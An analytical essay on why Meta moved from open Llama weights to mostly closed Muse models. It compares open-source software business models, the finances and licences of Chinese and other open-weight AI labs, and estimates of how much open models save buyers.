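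Zuckerberg also expected outsiders to lower Meta's costs, and in the letter he cited the billions that Meta said it had saved through Open Compute. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Meta might eventually spend $100 billion or more on AI. He gave the hypothetical example that if other people found ways to run the models 10% more cheaply, Meta would save about $10 billion. That October, he told analysts that Nvidia and AMD were adapting their chips to run Llama well, which helped Meta too. Meta hasn't published an estimate of what it has actually saved from outside work on Llama.

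Zuckerberg's other reason was Apple. He complained in the letter that its rules and fees had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone. When Apple made apps ask permission to track people, Meta estimated the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Owning a model protects Meta from such dependence even if it never releases the weights. Zuckerberg argued that Meta should release them because a model used only by Meta would fall behind, as the closed versions of Unix had fallen behind Linux.

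Zuckerberg never promised to open everything. He told Patel that Meta would stop opening its models if their abilities changed so much that releasing them would be irresponsible. He also said the economics would be trickier if the model itself became the product, because Meta would then be commoditising its own business. At the time, he didn't think the model had become the product.

But Meta already had some interest in selling AI. Court filings made public in 2025 showed that it took a share of revenue from some companies that hosted Llama, and that it had forecast $2 billion to $3 billion in generative AI revenue for that year. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that some people doubted Zuckerberg's explanation altogether and thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the market with a free model.

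### From Llama to Muse

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | For approved researchers | Non-commercial use |
| July 2023 to April 2025 | Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Open | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Never released | Announced while still in training |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's apps and selected partners |
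| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Paid access for developers |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed until October | Paid access for developers |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch | Meta wouldn't say whether it would open them |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed | Meta's own services |
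| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Muse Model License |

The release of Llama 4 went badly. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation in a public ranking where people vote on models' answers, and the version it released ranked far lower. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics also alleged the training data contained answers to benchmark tests, but Meta denied this. Newspapers reported that Meta delayed Behemoth, which was to be the largest Llama 4 model with nearly two trillion weights, because its engineers couldn't improve it enough.

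In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to open less. On an earnings call the same day as the essay, Zuckerberg said some models had become too big for most other people to use, so releasing them might mainly help competitors.

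Muse Spark came from Wang's new lab. At first, Meta offered it only to selected partners, so other developers couldn't buy access. Fortune (2026) called this more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Even then, Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

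The first of these was Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a personal computer. Meta distilled it from the closed Muse Spark, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. Nolan's article and ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported mostly political arguments from it. He warned against a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI, and wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones. These concerns could be sincere, but they don't explain how Meta would recover its costs, auestion central to the 2024 letter.

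### What the October licence allows

Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training. It has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and can run on two linked Apple desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven services that offered it on the first day. The announcement describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

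Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, sets out the licence conditions for Muse Spark Open. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse". Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and everyone must follow a list of acceptable uses. The licence permits internal research and applications. But its conditions also cover derived models and the text that Muse Spark Open produces, so it is unclear how freely a developer may train another model on that text.

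The revenue threshold comes to $240 million a year. That is twelve times the figure in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, but it applies to far more companies than Llama's threshold of 700 million users. Meta can use it to ask for a share of the income when a large cloud company sells access to the model. Lambert expects many smaller users to ignore the licence, and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

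Meta's condition on learning from Muse's output is awkward for Zuckerberg. Nine weeks earlier, in his August essay, he had defended distillation, writing that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models can't explain much about the release of Muse Spark Open, although *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) connects the two. The exemptions require a genuinely open licence, which the model probably doesn't have, and Kitson notes that a model that poses systemic risk has to meet all the rules anyway. Glimmer is a much better candidate for an exemption because it is small and has a standard open licence.

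### Did training become too expensive to share?

Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centres and servers, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. Not all of that is for training, since Meta also uses the data centres to select ads and run its apps. By comparison, Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of Nvidia chip time, which would cost $62 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

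Training cost alone is a poor explanation for why Meta closed its weights. Under the release rule, a company that needs a model must pay to train it whether or not it shares the result. When Patel asked in 2024 whether Meta would open a model that cost $10 billion, Zuckerberg said it would, as long as doing so helped Meta. There is also no sign that training became cheaper before Meta returned to open weights in August 2026.

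Zuckerberg's remark in July 2025 was about the models' size, not their cost, but size probably wasn't what kept Meta from releasing them openly. Muse Spark Open is twice as large as the biggest Llama 3.1 model, yet Meta released it, and outside companies were ready to host it at once.

Higher spending may still have mattered indirectly, because it gave Meta more reason to look for revenue from AI. *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Meta's first paid service for developers as part of that search.

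### Did Llama 4's failure change the strategy?

Meta rebuilt its AI team because of Llama 4. It called Muse Spark "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts", and the people in charge had changed. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that members of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Meta replied that its position on open source hadn't changed and that it would keep training both open and closed models.

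A disappointing model isn't usually a reason to close the next one. Few customers will pay for a weak model, so releasing it loses few sales. Behemoth was different because releasing it would have brought Meta more bad reviews, and few outsiders could have run it. Llama 4's failure therefore explains Behemoth's disappearance well, but it explains less well why Meta kept Muse Spark, a much better model, closed. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that independent tests showed Muse Spark closing the gap to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

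### Selling access and an assistant

In 2024, Zuckerberg could say that Meta didn't sell access to its models. By August 2026, Meta charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.2, according to Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026). Meta also offered a "Contributor" price of $0.10 and $0.20, which would cut the cost of a job using a million tokens of each kind from $5.50 to $0.30. Vercel, which resells access, says Contributor customers get the same model but let Meta train on what they send and receive.

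That discount points to another advantage of keeping a model closed. People who use Meta's paid service give the company money, data or both, and the data can help it train the next model. Meta gets neither money nor data when people run open weights on their own computers.

The timing fits this explanation fairly well. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a model it could keep closed and sell access to. Meta launched Muse Spark four months later, giving access to selected partners, and began selling access to all developers in July. It opened version 1.2 only after launching 1.3 and Wonder. By then, version 1.2 was ten weeks old, close to the twelve weeks it took a typical frontier model on OpenRouter to lose half its share of revenue.

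Meta hasn't given revenue as its reason for closing the weights, so the link is an inference from this sequence. Advertising is still by far its largest business, and if developers paid $1 billion a year for access, that would be well under 1% of its revenue. Losing those sales would still be a good reason to keep the weights closed if Meta gained less from a release, for example if opening the weights saved it only $500 million a year.

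Opening a model may also save Meta less than it did in 2024. Zuckerberg wanted an ecosystem of tools and chips that worked well with Llama. Muse Spark Open ran from the start on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and on popular programs for serving models, such as vLLM and SGLang, which already served many other companies' open models. Meta can use much of the same software for its closed models, so it now depends less on releasing its own models to get better tools.

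Meta also has a consumer product to protect. In September 2026 it launched Muse, an AI agent that runs on the Muse Spark model. Insider Monkey's *Meta’s (META) Muse Launch Turns the AI Debate toward Subscription Economics* describes the agent as a product for consumers and small businesses. MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026) reported in October that Meta hoped to earn new revenue from further services for small and medium-sized firms. A rival with Meta's best weights could build a competing assistant without paying to train a model.

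However, Meta opened a version of Muse Spark the month after it launched the assistant, which suggests that Meta doesn't regard every model in the family as part of the product. A competitor that downloads the weights doesn't get WhatsApp, Instagram or the people who use them. Zuckerberg told analysts in February 2024 that Meta opened its general infrastructure but kept its products private. An open model under a closed assistant would fit that policy. The assistant is a better reason for keeping Wonder closed, because a more capable model could persuade people to choose Meta's assistant over a rival's.

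### Was safety the reason?

Meta itself has given safety as one reason for keeping models closed. Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports that Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. In 2023, before it had much of a business selling models, Meta declined to release Voicebox because of the risk of misuse. Voicebox could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recording.

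Meta decides separately whether a model is safe to release openly. In its report of 28 April 2026, Meta (2026) judged the risks of Muse Spark acceptable "for release in Meta AI", its own assistant, where it can monitor and block requests. It then gave version 1.2 additional safety training before releasing the weights, and said the model met its thresholds. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score by only one point on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) had reported in August that the weights would come within a few weeks. They took more than nine weeks, possibly because of the extra training.

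Safety alone is a less convincing explanation for Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April, because the version it opened in October was newer. Meta may not have had time to prepare the first version for open release, but it hasn't published evidence of a particular danger that it later removed. Wang's mention of performance is also consistent with a commercial motive, since a company may keep its best model closed because it performs well.

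Yet in a September 2026 podcast, Zuckerberg said he was "much more worried about a small number of labs or people having control" of very capable AI, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He also criticised labs that train advanced models and don't release them at all. Meta offered access to Wonder the next month, so keeping the model's weights closed doesn't directly contradict him. But Meta still controls who can use it and on what terms.

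### Did Meta open its models because it was behind?

A company that trails the leaders has less to lose from releasing a model. Customers who want the best model will buy from someone else anyway, and stronger rivals learn little from the weights. The release can attract developers and engineers who would otherwise ignore the company.

Meta probably gave up few sales by releasing Muse Spark Open, because anyone willing to run downloaded weights could already get something better for free. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which both came out months earlier. It was still the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, which matters to customers who avoid Chinese ones. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, so Meta could gain a lot of attention with a model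 that wasn't the best available.

Nolan suggests that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors. That is an outsider's reading of Meta's motives, like the doubters' view in 2024. It also doesn't easily explain why Meta's next major model after Llama 4 was closed, since Meta was clearly behind by then. Meta kept Wonder closed too, although Lambert puts it behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

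The record better supports a change in how Meta treats its strongest model. In July 2024, Meta gave away its best Llama and sold almost nothing that depended on keeping it private. By October 2026, it sold access to its models, kept the best of them closed, and released an older one on terms that let it charge large resellers. The cost-centre argument predicts this change when a company starts selling something it previously only used, and Zuckerberg had described the same possibility to Patel. We can only infer that sales caused the change, because Meta also replaced its AI leadership and became more cautious about safety in the same period.

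## Can a company give away the product it sells?

Meta paid for Llama with advertising income, so it could give the model away without losing much revenue. Some companies without such income also publish the code or weights of their main product. Any customer can take the free copy, so these companies have to earn money by selling something that doesn't come with the download.

### Support, paid features and hosting

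Linux is free, but Red Hat sells support for it. A bank that runs its payments on Linux wants a tested version, years of security fixes and an engineer to call at night. In its last full financial year before IBM bought it, Red Hat had revenue of about $3.4 billion, 88% of it from subscriptions. IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019, in what was then the largest software acquisition ever, according to P3 Institute.

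But other companies can support the same code. Oracle has sold cheaper support for its own copy of Red Hat's system since 2006, and a project called CentOS gave away a nearly identical copy. Red Hat took over CentOS in 2014 and announced in 2020 that it would end the free copy. Since June 2023, Red Hat has given the exact source code of its main product only to its customers.

A company can also give away a basic edition and charge for closed additions, a model known as open core. GitLab, which makes a tool for storing and reviewing code, charges for features such as advanced security scans. The model's weakness is that it gives the company a reason to keep the free edition incomplete. If a volunteer writes a free version of a paid feature, the company would lose sales by adding it to the free edition.

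A company can also run the software for its customers and charge them by use. The database company MongoDB earned about 70% of its $2 billion revenue this way in the year to January 2025. Hosting doesn't require the company to hold back features, but anyone else with servers can host the same code.

Investors have made a lot of money from such companies. Bill Gurley writes for P3 Institute that IBM alone has spent more than $50 billion buying them, including $6.4 billion for HashiCorp in 2025 and $11 billion for Confluent in 2026. Gurley's former firm invested in several such companies, and his list leaves out those that failed.

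### Why database companies changed their licences

Suppose a database company takes in $100 million a year from hosting. It spends $60 million on servers and $30 million on development, which leaves a profit of $10 million. A cloud company that hosts the same code doesn't have to pay the developers, so it could charge 20% less and still make a profit of $20 million on the same amount of business. If the database company cut its price to match, it would lose $10 million a year.

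Amazon began selling a hosted version of the database Redis in 2013 and of the search engine Elasticsearch in 2015. Over the following years, the companies behind several popular projects restricted their licences.

| Software | Restricted from | What others did | Licence since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | Amazon built a compatible database | Still restricted |
| Elasticsearch | January 2021 | Amazon started a fork, OpenSearch | Open option added in August 2024 |
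| HashiCorp's Terraform | August 2023 | Smaller companies started a fork, OpenTofu | Still restricted |
| Redis | March 2024 | Large users started a fork, Valkey | Open option added in May 2025 |

MongoDB had used the AGPL, a licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications. A cloud company could comply by running the database unmodified and keeping its own management tools closed. MongoDB therefore wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the code for the whole service, including the tools for monitoring and backups. Large cloud companies were unlikely to do that, so in practice they would have to buy a different licence from MongoDB. The Open Source Initiative doesn't recognise the SSPL as an open-source licence.

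Amazon did neither, and in January 2019 it launched DocumentDB, a database that accepts MongoDB's commands but doesn't use the restricted code. MongoDB's own hosting business still grew quickly, but it was already growing before the licence change. In 2024, the RedMonk analyst Rachel Stephens compared the finances of several companies before and after they restricted their licences and found no clear sign that doing so had increased their growth or value.

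HashiCorp's dispute was mainly with smaller companies. Terraform sets up servers from written instructions, and several start-ups sold services built on it. HashiCorp's new licence forbade using Terraform in products that competed with its own, so these start-ups funded OpenTofu in order to stay in business.

### How Redis lost its largest users

Redis keeps data in a computer's memory, where programs can reach it much faster than on a disk. Websites use it to store data such as login sessions and shopping baskets. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo released Redis in 2009 under the BSD licence, which lets people use the code even in closed-source products. The company now called Redis later employed Sanfilippo. In 2018, it promised that the core of Redis would always keep the BSD licence, and it led the project after Sanfilippo stepped down in 2020.

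On 20 March 2024, Redis announced that it would release new versions of its software under either the Server Side Public License (SSPL) or a licence of its own that forbids selling the software as a hosted service. It complained that the largest cloud companies were commoditising its investment. But its own employees had written only about a fifth of the recent code changes, according to a count by LWN. Engineers at Tencent had written about a quarter, and Alibaba, Huawei and Amazon had also contributed.

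Eight days later, the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last BSD-licensed version of Redis. Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap backed it, and several people who had maintained Redis while working for other companies moved to the fork. The first release came out within a month. That October, Amazon began selling hosted Valkey for 20% to 33% less than its hosted Redis. Microsoft didn't join, because it had an agreement with Redis to keep selling the original.

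Ericsson and Snap don't sell databases. Redis was a cost centre for them, so they had the usual reasons to share the work and avoid depending on one supplier. Amazon and Google do sell hosted databases, but they earn their money from the service and lose nothing if the code is free. Here the cost-centre argument worked against the company whose product was the code. A large user has a reason to join a fork if

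licence fee > cost of maintaining the fork ÷ number of firms sharing it + cost of switching

Suppose maintaining the fork costs $12 million a year, six firms share it, and switching costs each of them the equivalent of $1 million a year. The fork then costs each firm $3 million a year. The vendor can't charge them more than that for long, even if the software is worth $20 million a year to each. Switching from Redis was cheap because Valkey began as an exact copy, so most programs that used Redis worked with Valkey unchanged.

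In May 2025, the company made Redis open source again by adding the AGPL as a third choice of licence for Redis 8. Sanfilippo had rejoined the company some months earlier and argued for the change. Rowan Trollope, the chief executive, said the restrictions had achieved their aim, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with the Redis community. His claim that they had achieved their aim is generous, because although Amazon and Google stopped using new Redis code without paying, their fork meant they no longer needed it.

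Valkey's backers didn't return to Redis. Valkey still has the BSD licence, so Redis can copy its improvements, but Valkey can't take Redis's AGPL code without changing its own licence. The companies that jointly control Valkey would also have had little reason to trust a second promise from Redis.

### What the open-weight labs earn

The AI labs DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax in China and Mistral in France give away their main models and have no large business to pay for them. They mostly sell access to models on servers they own or rent, as MongoDB does with its database.

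Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts. Their figures below come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot come from press reports collected in LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), and Mistral's comes from its chief executive, Arthur Mensch. An annual rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so it can be much higher than what a fast-growing company has actually earned.

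| Company | Revenue | Loss | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million in the first half of 2026 | $308 million | Hosted models (87%) |
| MiniMax | $117 million in the first half of 2026 | $358 million | Hosted models and business services (63%), its own apps (37%) |
| DeepSeek | About $70 million from January to July 2026 | Not published | Hosted models |
| Moonshot | Annual rate above $300 million in June 2026 | Not published | Subscriptions and hosted models |
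| Mistral | Annual rate above $400 million in February 2026 | Not published | Business contracts and hosted models |

Z.ai's revenue was five times as high as a year earlier, and MiniMax's was almost four times as high. But Z.ai spent 2.2 times its revenue on research and development, and MiniMax spent 2.5 times. Hosting models also leaves them little money for research. Z.ai's gross margin on hosted models was 24.6%. A year earlier, when its main business was installing models on customers' own computers, its gross margin on that work was 59%.

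MiniMax reports that its overall gross margin rose from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9% in early 2026. But its margin for all of 2025 was 25.4%, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026), so it must have been much higher in late 2025 than in early 2026.

The companies' earlier losses look worse than they were. Mo, Pan and Chen of Reuters report net losses for 2025 of 4.72 billion yuan at Z.ai and $1.87 billion at MiniMax. Z.ai's adjusted loss, which leaves out some accounting charges, was 3.18 billion yuan. When a start-up's value rises before it lists, its accounts can record a loss because the company owes more, on paper, to investors with special shares. Such paper losses made up $254 million of MiniMax's $402 million loss in the first half of 2025.

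Sales have grown since June. LatePost reports that Z.ai's annualized revenue reached $1.6 billion in August and MiniMax's passed $800 million, although neither company has explained exactly how it calculates the figure. At that rate, Z.ai would bring in $800 million in half a year. Its overall gross margin of 26% would leave about $210 million after the cost of serving customers, which is two thirds of what it spent on research in the first half of the year. By the same calculation, MiniMax would cover only about a quarter of its research spending. Z.ai could plausibly break even if its margin keeps rising, but only if it also stops increasing its research budget.

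Closed labs have also spent far more than they earned, so open weights can't be the only reason for these losses. But closed labs sell much more. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in July, about forty times Z.ai's in August. Anthropic also has better models and richer customers, so the comparison can't show how much revenue Z.ai gives up by releasing its weights.

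### Why customers pay for a free model

Z.ai sells the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription that lets programmers use its models inside coding tools. By the end of March 2026, the plan had more than 242,000 paying developers, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). Z.ai had raised the plan's price by 30% the month before. Between January and August, it roughly doubled the average price it charged developers to use its models in their own programs, while use of its platform grew more than fortyfold.

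Customers paid these prices even though they could download GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets any company host it. Few customers have the chips to run such a model or want the trouble of running it. Lambert saw the same demand for Moonshot's coding plans.

Z.ai argues that open weights help its sales because wide use brings feedback from real tasks. That is plausible, but people who run the weights privately don't automatically send Z.ai their data. The free release may help more as advertising. It lets a little-known company reach developers abroad who might never have tried a closed Chinese model. MiniMax got 61% of its revenue from outside mainland China.

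The shortage of chips may also explain much of the price rises. When every host is full, Z.ai can charge more than its costs without losing customers to another host of the same weights. If chips become plentiful, other hosts could undercut it, as in the database example.

### How the labs limit what they give away

Moonshot has changed its licence to get money from other companies that host its models. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, mainly required credit. Willison quotes its condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence instead requires companies that sell access to the model to negotiate a contract if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year, a twelfth of the old revenue threshold. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every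 cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The condition doesn't apply to a bank that runs K3 for its own staff, since the bank isn't selling access.

Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue they would earn from Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report that Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* summarises. The companies had not reached an agreement at the time of the report. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot already shares revenue with smaller platforms, including one run by China's Chinasoft.

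A 30% share would be a good deal for Moonshot. If a cloud company sold $100 million of access to K3, Moonshot would receive $30 million without supplying any chips. If Moonshot made the same sales itself at Z.ai's margin of 24.6%, it would keep $24.6 million after paying for the servers. Moonshot's own margin isn't public, however, and some of the cloud companies' customers would otherwise have bought from Moonshot directly.

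*为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (李, 2026) compares the K3 licence and a similar one for MiniMax's M3 with the licence changes at MongoDB and Elastic. The labs face the same free riding, but their customers can't respond with a fork like Valkey. A few dozen engineers can keep a database up to date, whereas a group that forked Kimi K2 would soon have to pay for a new training run to catch up with K3. A host that dislikes Moonshot's terms can still offer another lab's model. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 are both available under the MIT licence, and as long as they are nearly as good as K3, they limit what Moonshot can charge.

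Courts also may not enforce these licences, which rely on copyright. RedMonk points out that the law hasn't settled whether copyright covers weights. Large cloud companies would probably still rather pay than risk a lawsuit, but a small host in another country might not. Contracts with customers are safer. Databricks, for example, offers Kimi models on terms that forbid customers from using the models or their output to build a competing model.

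The labs can also delay releasing the weights. Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and released the weights about eleven days later. RedMonk finds that Chinese labs typically wait 10 to 14 days, while American companies often wait 100 or more. If a model's revenue halved every twelve weeks from its launch, it would earn about 9% of its lifetime revenue in the first 11 days and 56% in the first 100. These figures are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues measured that half-life for a model's share of a growing market, where revenue falls more slowly than share. Eleven days is therefore too short to protect much of Moonshot's income.

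Finally, a lab can release some models and keep others closed. Mistral launched Mistral Medium 3 as a closed model in May 2025. That December, it released the larger Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache licence and Devstral 2, a large coding model, under a licence that excludes companies with revenue above $20 million a month. Z.ai restricts its models' most sensitive cybersecurity abilities to researchers and institutions it has verified, but it gives safety as the reason.

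### Alibaba's largest Qwen models

By 2024, Alibaba sold its Qwen-Max models only as a paid service but released the weights of smaller models. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September. It went further in 2026 and stopped releasing the weights of its leading models, as Thompson writes in Stratechery.

On 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and said it would soon release the weights. It released them in August under two licences. According to RedMonk, the full model, with 2.4 trillion weights, has a licence that restricts commercial use, while a smaller version, with 27 billion weights, has the standard Apache licence. Almost anyone can host the smaller version because it runs on a single good computer.

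Thompson suspects Alibaba changed course because of politics. The week before the preview, China's president, Xi Jinping, had urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in AI. Alibaba may also have worried that developers would move to Kimi if its best model stayed closed. The timing fits both explanations, but Alibaba could have decided earlier for other reasons. The restrictive licence suggests it still wanted to protect its cloud revenue.

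### Who pays the difference?

Investors have covered most of the losses that Z.ai and MiniMax disclose. In July 2026, Z.ai sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), thirteen times its loss over the previous six months. MiniMax raised about $2 billion the same month from new shares and from bonds that lenders can convert into shares.

Moonshot's investors valued it at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and were discussing a valuation of $50 billion by September 2026. By then it had filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, hoping to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, says the company is considering a second listing in Shanghai partly because it needs cash. The investors expect to make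 a profit, so they are paying for the free weights only in that they bear Moonshot's losses until it earns enough from its services.

A parent company can wait longer. Alibaba pays for Qwen out of its shopping and cloud businesses, and Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund originally paid for DeepSeek, which he founded. But DeepSeek needed outside money in 2026. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's first external round, in June, valued it at more than $50 billion. It raised almost $16 billion more in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The two rounds total more than 300 times the revenue DeepSeek reportedly earned in the first seven months of the year.

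The Chinese state pays for part of this too, mostly as an investor. State-backed institutions took part in DeepSeek's October funding round, and China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, invested in Moonshot in May. RedMonk says an $8 billion national AI fund helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek alone raised almost three times the size of that fund in 2026, some of it from private companies.

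Direct government grants seem to be small, at least at the two listed labs, Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies usually record such grants as other income, which in the first half of 2026 was 41 million yuan at Z.ai and $8 million at MiniMax, about 2% of each company's loss. Those figures also include returns on the companies' savings. The accounts would not show other kinds of help, such as cheap computing or a public agency choosing a Chinese model over a better foreign one.

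The Chinese government has openly said it wants the country's open models to succeed. P3 Institute notes that the five-year plan approved in March 2026 includes support for open-source communities, and the government's 2026 work report calls for Chinese models to lead open-source AI worldwide. In Stratechery, Thompson explains this as an attempt to commoditise a complement. China is strong in manufacturing and robotics, so cheap AI models would make what it sells more valuable. They would also take revenue from American labs.

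If Thompson is right, the state could gain from open models even if the labs never make a profit, just as Nvidia can. Ordinary shareholders in the labs couldn't, so they would have reason to press for stricter licences or longer delays. Moonshot has already tightened its licence while preparing to list.

### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

OpenAI earns its money from closed models, but in August 2025 it released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, under the Apache licence. They have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, and were its first open-weight large language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

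That January, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. In Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy*, published a few months before OpenAI's own release, analysts gave commercial reasons for offering open weights. David Schubmehl of the research firm IDC thought OpenAI felt pressure from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Google, which all offered models that customers could adapt. The investor Matthieu Lavergne expected developers who started with a free model to buy other OpenAI products later. Banks and hospitals might also want open models, since some can't legally send sensitive data to an outside company.

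The release also put OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud for the first time. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had kept its closed models off Amazon's cloud, but Amazon could host gpt-oss like any other open model.

OpenAI gave up little in return. It said the larger gpt-oss model performed about as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, one of its cheaper paid models. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, and kept the weights closed. Training the larger gpt-oss model was also cheap by OpenAI's standards. It took about 2.1 million hours of Nvidia chip time, which would cost $4.2 million at the $2 an hour used earlier for Llama. This excludes research, but OpenAI had already paid for most of that to build the models it sells.

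OpenAI has since released other weights, but for a narrower purpose. In October 2025, it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check whether text breaks rules written by the user. RedMonk's August 2026 history of OpenAI's releases still listed gpt-oss as the company's most recent open model. By then, gpt-oss was a year old, and OpenAI was selling far more capable models without releasing their weights.

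## Do open weights lower buyers' costs and rivals' prices?

If open weights commoditise AI models, buyers should pay less for the same work, and sellers of closed models should have to cut their prices. The first effect is easier to measure because the companies that host open models publish their prices. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched them with scores from two organisations that test models. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the world market for this kind of access to models.

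| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 79% | 21% |
| Share of revenue | 96% | 4% |
| Average price per million tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| Average score on hard science questions, relative to closed models | 100% | 90% |

Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price gap to competition between hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). The study had no data on what closed models cost to run, so it can't show how much of the gap was profit.

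Open models were also catching up faster. In the first half of 2024, an open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed one on the science questions. A year later, it took 13. Yet Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones, after allowing for price and test scores.

### The estimated saving of $24.8 billion

To put a value on this, Nagle and Yue looked at each closed model in each week of that summer and searched for an open model that scored higher and cost less. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on the science questions and by 52% to 46% on coding, at $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. Whenever such a model existed, they moved all the closed model's tokens to it. Spending fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement, with a median of 70.6%. They then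 applied the median to an estimate of the whole market in 2025:

$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

The market estimate is itself uncertain because it starts from the investment firm Menlo Ventures' figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumes rapid growth for the rest of the year. Without that growth, the market would be $17.2 billion and the saving about $12 billion.

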